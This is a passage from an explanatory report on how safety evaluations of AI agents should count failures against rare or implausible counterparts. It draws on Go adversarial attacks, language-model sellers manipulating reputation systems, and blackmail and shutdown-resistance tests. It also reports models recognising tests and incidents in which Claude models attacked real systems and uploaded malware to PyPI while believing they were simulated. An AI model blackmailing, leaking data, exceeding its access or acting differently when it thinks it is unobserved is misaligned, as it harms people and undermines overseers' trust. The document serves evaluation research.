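| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on the attacker's effort as well as the defence. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Five months later, after more defensive training, KataGo lost 56% of its games to a newly trained adversary at the same level of search.

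The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary, trained against the nine-round program with less than 5% of that program's training compute, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. But a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks, and one adversary found a weakness that did not involve rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones at the wrong moment and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

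Resistance to an old attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the next one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original adversary. We can't tell from those games how the combined network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

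In March 2026, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers added examples by hand. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", since rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover them all.

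A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, suggested a reason why new attacks keep turning up. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has learned little about them and has many separate flaws. An adversary finds one or two flaws, exploits them and has no reason to look for the rest. So the number of attacks an evaluator has found is a poor guide to how many remain.

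### Who gains from the failure?

Several features of Go made the attack easy to develop and copy. One player's loss is the other's win, anyone can practise against a private copy of KataGo, and an attacker who fails loses only a game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

Sellers who try to cheat a purchasing agent risk losing their accounts, and the agent's developers can change it after the first complaints. But if the agent is a commercial product, a seller could buy a copy and practise on it in private.

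The seller also needs to gain from the agent's failure. A weakness can attract more exploiters because they gain from it. Self-ruining sellers don't gain, so even if the agent failed with every one of them, ordinary sellers would have no reason to start acting the same way. This is also true of the saboteurs in Lauffer and colleagues' coin game. The exception is a co-player with a motive outside the game, such as the spiteful rival.

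Poor play alone doesn't show whether a co-player will respond to an agent's weakness. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to profit from weak opponents, adopts what it calls the standard assumption that flawed opponents don't adapt. The assumption makes sense for people who lose money through their mistakes. The Go adversary also looked like a flawed player, but it won through its odd moves, so people copied them.

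### Do co-players choose whom they deal with?

Exploiters that can choose their targets can also do more damage without becoming more numerous. Suppose they still make up 0.49% of sellers, but each approaches the purchasing agent ten times as often as an ordinary seller. They then account for about 4.7% of the agent's deals, and the agent's failure rate rises from 0.48% to 2.2%.

A marketplace that matched buyers and sellers at random would prevent this, although sellers could still become exploiters. Motorway traffic is closer to random matching. Drivers mostly don't choose which car they end up behind, and only the occasional insurance fraudster gains from a crash. Fixed frequencies are therefore easier to defend in Feng and colleagues' highway simulation than for the purchasing agent.

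### Exploitation by language model agents

Language models can find profitable weaknesses without instructions to look for them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market in which language models ran the sellers and buyers had only a reputation system to protect them. The researchers probed the sellers for signs that they intended to manipulate it, and measured how often this happened for different weaknesses:

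| Weakness in the reputation system | Rate of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Buyers' monitoring is not yet effective in the early rounds | 43.4% ± 14.0 |
| A good name earned on cheap goods also covers expensive ones | 23.2% ± 7.6 |
| Ratings fall only some time after a seller cheats | 16.2% ± 4.3 |

The paper concludes that sellers favoured weaknesses where they could expect the least harm from being caught. Their actions supported this, since some listed counterfeits or left the market and came back. This is evidence that the same model can be an ordinary seller in one market and an exploiter in another, depending on which is more profitable. However, the sellers exploited the market's rules rather than a flaw in a particular buyer, and the main figures measure intentions more than completed frauds.

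*EvoEmo* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find patterns of emotional expression that help one language model exploit another when they bargain over price. The evolved patterns significantly changed the outcome. The paper argues that agents with a fixed emotional style are easy to exploit because their responses are predictable. As in Go, researchers ran the search, so the result shows that someone who wanted such a method could develop one.

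Models may be less able to do this during an ordinary negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could work out what their counterpart wanted but did not reliably turn this knowledge into a strategy over several turns. This limitation makes independent discovery less likely, but it offers little protection once someone has written the method down, because a seller can put the method in its agent's instructions.

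These studies show language models discovering or using manipulations, but they did not track manipulations spreading from one independent operator to another. The evidence of such spread is much better in Go.

### A weight based on incentive and cost

Past frequency is a reasonable weight for a co-player that nobody has a reason to imitate. For the others, an evaluator also needs to estimate whether imitation would pay. Research on *strategic classification* starts from a similar calculation. In the usual model, as *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes it, people affected by a decision rule alter their own details if the better outcome is worth more than the cost of the change. For a co-player of kind *i*, the calculation could be

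profit from switching = *N* × (*f*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) − *d*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ is the tested agent's failure rate, *g*ᵢ is what the co-player gains from each failure, and *c*ᵢ is the average cost of an attempt, including lost honest business and the risk of a ban. *N* is the number of attempts before someone fixes the weakness, and *d*ᵢ is the one-off cost of learning the method.

Suppose an exploiter gains $200 from each failure and each attempt costs $30. An attempt on the original purchasing agent, which fails 40% of the time, earns $50 on average (40% of $200, minus $30). An attempt on the warier rival loses $10 on average. If the method costs $5,000 to discover, the first exploiter breaks even after 100 attempts on the original agent, while someone who can copy the method for $100 breaks even after two.

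The evaluator's own search gives a rough idea of how hard a weakness is to find. If a generator found it in an afternoon on one computer, an attacker with similar access could probably find it too. Reports should state how much computing and what access each successful search needed. The gains and costs of an attempt are harder to estimate, because sellers can change many things besides price. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* mentions product descriptions, search rankings, advertising and contract length, among others.

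An evaluator should therefore weight a co-player by the incentive and the cost of becoming it, as well as by its past frequency. If switching isn't profitable, even for someone who can copy the method cheaply, the evaluator can use the past frequency as the weight. This applies to self-ruining sellers without an outside backer. If switching is profitable, the evaluator should raise the weight from the past frequency to the share that co-players of that kind could reach before something stops them. For the original purchasing agent, the company would need a reason to believe that exploiters will stay below 1.8% of sellers, such as a limit on new accounts or a quick way to fix the agent.

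## How should a failure against an implausible co-player count in a safety claim?

A safety claim is a statement of how safe an agent is, with the evidence and assumptions behind it. The purchasing agent fails in 80% of its deals with self-ruining sellers, but it will almost never meet them. How much those failures should count depends first on what the evaluator is claiming, since "the agent is safe" can mean at least four things.

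### The same failures under four claims

| Claim | Example | Effect of the failures with self-ruining sellers |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate in deployment | The agent fails in fewer than 1% of deals | They add 0.008 percentage points |
| A bound over a stated class of co-players | No seller that has to make a profit beats the agent in more than half of its deals | None, because these sellers are outside the class |
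| The absence of a disposition | The agent doesn't drop its spending rules when a seller puts it under pressure | They count against the claim if an agent without this tendency would have failed less often |
| The absence of a way to cause harm | No seller can make the agent pay out more than $10,000 in one deal | A single payment above $10,000 disproves the claim |

The bound is useful only if real sellers have to make a profit. A spiteful rival whose owner covers its losses doesn't have to, so the company would have no assurance about that seller.

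One counterexample disproves the claim about payments, however strange the seller is, as long as a real seller could have done the same things. If the simulation let the seller edit the agent's records directly, which a real seller couldn't do, the payment would not be evidence of how the agent would behave in deployment.

An agent's tendency to attempt a harmful act is easy to confuse with its ability to carry it out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, calls the first propensity and the second capability. An agent may be able to overspend when ordered to and still have no tendency to do so. The paper accepts that capability alone creates a risk, but treats it as a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

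### Discounting the failure by its probability

When Uesato and colleagues estimate risk, they use importance weights to count each failure in proportion to how likely its situation is.

The argument for weighting a failure by how common the co-player is has three premises: the company cares about the total harm over all its deals, the evaluator can roughly estimate that frequency, and the co-player won't become more common because the agent is weak against it. All three are reasonable for self-ruining sellers without an outside backer, but the third does not hold for exploiters.

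An evaluator can discount failures for rarity and still count some as worse than others. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that considers one accident worse than the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. If its car crashes more than once per 100 million miles, the company would do better to keep it off the road, even though nearly every mile is uneventful.

### When 800 failures outweigh 47,600

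Suppose many companies use the purchasing agent and it makes ten million deals a year. With the deployment shares from the first section, the failures would be:

| Sellers | Deals per year | Original agent's failures | Warier rival's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Hard bargainers | 950,000 | 19,000 | 28,500 |
| Exploiters | 49,000 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| Self-ruining | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
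| **All** | 10,000,000 | **48,400** | **123,600** |

Self-ruining sellers account for 1.7% of the original agent's failures. If every failure costs $200, these sellers account for $160,000 of a total loss of $9.68 million, and the original agent is a much better choice.

But a seller that will accept bankruptcy to hurt its customer may do far more damage per deal, for instance by supplying parts that stop a factory. The table keeps the cost of all other failures at $200:

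| Cost of one failure with a self-ruining seller | Original agent, total loss | Warier rival, total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $9.7 million | $24.7 million |
| $11,900 | $19.0 million | $27.1 million |
| $25,000 | $29.5 million | $29.7 million |
| $100,000 | $89.5 million | $44.7 million |

At $11,900 each, the 800 failures cost as much as the other 47,600 combined. Above about $25,300 per failure, or 126 times the ordinary cost, the rival becomes the better choice. This threshold depends on the estimated share of self-ruining sellers. If they made up 0.02% of deployment instead of 0.01%, the threshold would be about $12,600.

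If a single failure could ruin a company, an evaluator assessing the claim that this will never happen needs the chance of at least one such failure, not the expected loss. Even if self-ruining sellers were a thousand times rarer than estimated, the agent would meet about one a year and fail with it 80% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 55%. Capping each payment would protect the companies better than estimating the sellers' share more precisely.

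### Counting the failure in full

Some evaluators reject the discount because the weights for rare co-players are guesses and attackers don't turn up at random. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it every time. On this view, the relevant figure is the worst-case failure rate, which is 80% for the purchasing agent.

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers. A classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. By 2018, well over fifty papers had studied an attacker who receives a random image and may make only a small change to it. Researchers usually measured the classifier's accuracy when this attacker was always present and always looked for the worst possible change.

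Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable and found no convincing case. A common example was a self-driving car misreading a stop sign with tiny alterations. They pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

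The same objection applies to sellers that ruin themselves. A competitor who wants to halt the company's production might find it cheaper to buy up a scarce part than to run a shop at a loss. If attackers choose their method, the methods they would choose deserve full weight, but many failures in a generated pool involve methods they wouldn't choose.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence that holds against an unrealistic attacker can fail against a more realistic one. The best defence for images of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background freely but left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. In another attack, they drew a random line across the image and needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without any access to the classifier's workings.

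A defence can also make a system less safe by increasing its errors on ordinary inputs. If the system is an image classifier, an attacker can then submit unaltered images until it gets one wrong. The warier purchasing agent has this problem, since it fails with ordinary sellers ten times as often as the original agent. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state which inputs they expect and how much weight they attach to each kind of error.

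Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's contributors, took a different view of how to measure security. He argued that the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. A weakness could occupy a tiny part of the space of images and still be easy to exploit. But he also thought it usually too pessimistic to assume that an attacker is always present, and too optimistic to assume that one never is, so he wanted the test to approximate deployment, including how often attackers appear.

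If *a* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, a defence improves overall accuracy when

*a* × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − *a*) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs).

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence was worth using only if attackers of the kind tested were present at least 7.1% of the time, which means it gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on ordinary images. A second defence was more robust than the undefended classifier and more accurate on ordinary images than the first defence, but however often attackers were present, one of those two did better.

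Later work has partly met the demand for realistic threats. In a talk, the security researcher Carlini (2021) urged colleagues to attack real systems such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, which an attacker may be able to query only a few times or not at all. The attack on Go programs went further, because people learned a computer's method and used it themselves. These examples show that some strange attacks are practical, but they don't give a value of *a* for any other system. An evaluator who counts a failure in full has in effect set *a* to 100%.

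### Treating the failure as a symptom

A failure can also be evidence of a tendency that could appear with other co-players. Suppose the purchasing agent loses money to self-ruining sellers because it abandons its spending rules whenever a seller sets a tight deadline. Ordinary sellers can set tight deadlines too, so this weakness would show up much more often than self-ruining sellers do.

How strongly a failure supports this explanation depends on how an agent without the disposition would have done:

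odds of the disposition after a failure = odds before × (failure rate with the disposition / failure rate without it).

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has the tendency. If self-ruining sellers beat 90% of agents that have it and 70% of agents that don't, one failure against such a seller raises that chance only to 12.5%. If an otherwise ordinary seller with a tight deadline beats 20% of agents that have the tendency and 1% of those that don't, one failure raises it to 69%. These rates are invented, but they show why a failure that looks alarming can be weak evidence about an agent when the co-player is extreme enough to beat almost any agent.

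The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of language model tests that Anthropic published in 2025. The models played an AI assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the assistant learned from the company's email that an employee was having an affair, and could blackmail that employee to further its goal. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, which defends such tests, describes models from different developers as choosing harmful actions consistently and at similar rates. These actions included blackmail and leaking confidential documents to competitors.

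Summerfield and colleagues accept that the tests show models can produce such behaviour. They object to conclusions about propensity or how common the behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived scenario. They note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray a friend on stage doesn't predict how the actor behaves at home.

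Summerfield and colleagues also want control conditions that separate the behaviour from the story around it. In some tests of shutdown resistance, a model receives instructions both to complete its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on. They suggest giving a model an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it is just as inconsistent there, the original result may show only how it handles contradictions.

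Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports two main replies from the researchers behind the blackmail tests. Aengus Lynch agreed that the team kept closing off options until the harmful one was the best way to reach the goal. But he denied that this amounted to telling the model to do it, because the model could always decide that the act was harmful and accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger wrote that the team had made it very clear that the results came from stress-testing and didn't represent normal use.

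These replies defend a narrower claim than the one Summerfield and colleagues criticise. A single scenario in which a model blackmails somebody disproves the claim that its training prevents blackmail in every situation, but it can't show how often the model would do so at a real company. To draw conclusions about real companies from the scenario, an evaluator would have to argue that the model could receive similar messages there, that it would respond in the same way and that the response would do harm.

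*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* supports the first of those steps. It argues that real deployment includes many strange set-ups because of common prompting techniques, the software people build around models, and bugs. A scenario can therefore have unrealistic details and still resemble something that happens. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how closely contrived prompts resemble the ones businesses use.

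In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne finds the paper's core recommendations hard to dispute and suspects that people disagree partly about how far its criticisms apply. People also disagree about the burden of proof. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that, with catastrophe at stake, researchers should accept any kind of evidence of scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want). They reply that researchers must assess evidence without bias, whatever the stakes.

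An evaluator can follow this advice and still act on a small probability. If a failure could cost $100 million and a $50,000 safeguard would prevent it, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the probability of the failure is above 0.05%. High stakes lower the probability at which the company should act, but they are no reason to raise the estimate of how likely the failure is.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic looked for more concrete cases, in which an agent alters records, hides a code change, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person standing in for a user. Developers can use these cases to measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This is good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence that the underlying tendency has gone, since a model may have learned to handle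 one well-known scenario.

### Excluding the failure as an artefact

Another response is to leave the failure out. Before testing starts, Wang and colleagues do this by capping preferences, and Lauffer and colleagues do it with a rationality test. The argument is that the failure happened only because the co-player behaved in a way no real counterpart would.

Evaluators often check whether a co-player is implausible but assume that its implausible behavior caused the failure. In the deadline example, the self-ruining seller is implausible, but the failure was caused by a tight deadline, which is plausible. Removing the seller from the results would also remove the evidence of a common problem.

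People sometimes also exclude a failure because no agent could have avoided it. Such a failure adds nothing to the agent's regret, but it still matters for a claim about harm, because the company loses the money either way and may need to keep such sellers off its platform. Most of the purchasing agent's failures with self-ruining sellers were avoidable, as the comparison with the warier rival showed.

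### Can an odd counterpart give the test away?

A language model may also treat an implausible co-player as a sign that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result.

*It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports which features Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned most often when it judged such tests unrealistic. Many of them concern how the other party behaves:

| Feature of the test | Share of judgements that mentioned it |
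|---|---|
| Later instructions directly contradict the original ones | 97% |
| Explicit threats if the AI doesn't follow the contradictory instructions | 89% |
| References to monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% |
| Embedded emails or documents that people don't usually share with an AI | 74% |

Real customers also contradict themselves and make threats. A model that takes these features as proof of a test will sometimes be wrong.

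Many researchers worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* argues that this often makes benchmarks overestimate how trustworthy models are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell evaluation from deployment when asked. The result is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than it would be if the models couldn't tell the difference.

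A model may also recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning. To address this, Anthropic has developed a measure, the realism win rate, which compares a test transcript with transcripts from real use.

Believing that it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

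In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the situation was real, the model acknowledged possible real harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

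Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it 150 times with each of several models. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but described the people or agents it encountered as bots or actors.

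That last group bears directly on how to count failures against implausible co-players. An evaluator might want to dismiss a failure because the agent harmed a seller that it took for a simulated one. This would be reasonable if the agent never made the same mistake about a real seller. Otherwise, the failure rate in deployment is

An agent's failure rate with real sellers can be estimated as (share of real sellers it takes for fake) × (failure rate when it thinks a seller is fake) + (share it takes for real) × (failure rate when it thinks a seller is real).

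Suppose the agent mistakes 2% of real sellers for fake ones, and fails with 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.9%, and nearly 90% of the failures involve sellers it mistook for fake. The company would need to measure how often the agent makes this mistake with real sellers who are merely odd, such as the confused person who keeps sending orders to the wrong address.

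Anthropic has doubts about its own simulation. When a model concluded that it was in a simulation, it was right, and the messages supposedly from people may have revealed the test because a language model wrote them. The program that ran the test was also designed to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of the rate in deployment. The real incidents are better evidence that a model can misjudge its surroundings and do harm, but there were only four of them.

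The assessment also corrects Anthropic's July statement that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding events, the copies were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. An evaluator should likewise not exclude a failure just because the agent's reasoning calls the co-player fake.

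### Ways to report the failures

A single combined score hides most of these disagreements. Evaluators have several alternatives, and each leaves a different part of the judgement to the reader:

| Report | For the purchasing agent | What the reader can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate figures | 0.1%, 2%, 40% and 80% for the four groups | Apply other frequencies or costs | Someone may quote the 80% as the agent's failure rate |
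| Stated weights | 0.48%, with self-ruining sellers at 0.01% and exploiters at 0.49% | Check the weights and recalculate | The result looks more certain than the weights are |
| A stated class | At most 40% with the tested kinds of seller that have to make a profit | Check whether real sellers belong to the class | Testing may have missed the worst member |
| Follow-up tests | Failure rates as the seller becomes more realistic | See which feature causes the failure | The changes may alter more than realism |

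Reporting the weights alongside separate figures for each group works well, because readers need those figures to recalculate the weighted rate. The report should also say how severe a failure is in each group, since severity can reverse the choice between the two agents.

The evaluator also has to say how thoroughly they searched the stated class. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 published defences to be less robust than reported. They also suggest checking that an attacker with more options does at least as well as one with fewer, as it should, because it can always copy the weaker attacker. If the agent appears safer against all sellers than against sellers that have to make a profit, the wider search missed something.

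Follow-up tests do the most to separate a symptom from an artefact. The evaluator starts with the implausible co-player and makes it more realistic one step at a time, keeping everything else the same. Here are two invented sets of results for a self-ruining seller, with each row adding a change to the previous one:

| Version of the seller | Failure rate, first case | Failure rate, second case |
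|---|---|---|
| Accepts any loss, including bankruptcy | 80% | 80% |
| Loses at most $5,000 on a deal | 12% | 74% |
| A competitor of the company covers its losses | 12% | 71% |
| Has a normal record of earlier deals | 9% | 66% |
| Pays for its own losses and makes a profit overall | 2% | 45% |

In the first case, the failures depended mostly on the seller's willingness to lose unlimited amounts, which hardly any real seller has, so the original 80% can keep its tiny weight. In the second, the agent still fails in nearly half its deals with a seller that could easily exist, so the evaluator should treat the weakness as common and also test for it against ordinary sellers and hard bargainers.

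Anthropic's assessment includes a real test of this kind. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Researchers replayed the incident with one piece of evidence changed at a time and measured how often the model continued to act against the target:

| Change to the evidence | Runs in which the model acted against the target |
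|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct message prohibiting access | 0% |

Making the target more realistic had almost no effect, but setting clearer limits on what the model was allowed to do had a large effect. An evaluator who had changed only the realism might have concluded that nothing would stop the model.

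*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* automates part of the process for written prompts. It scores how much a prompt looks like real use, rewrites it to look more realistic without changing its meaning, and has another model compare the answers to the two versions. On 371 role-playing prompts, the rewriting raised the average realism score by 30%. The score comes from a probe, a simple classifier, so it measures how closely a prompt resembles real use by that classifier's standard, not how likely anyone is to send it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* makes the related point that results only describe behaviour under conditions similar to the test. An evaluator who has made a seller realistic step by step therefore still needs a separate estimate of how often such a seller will turn up.
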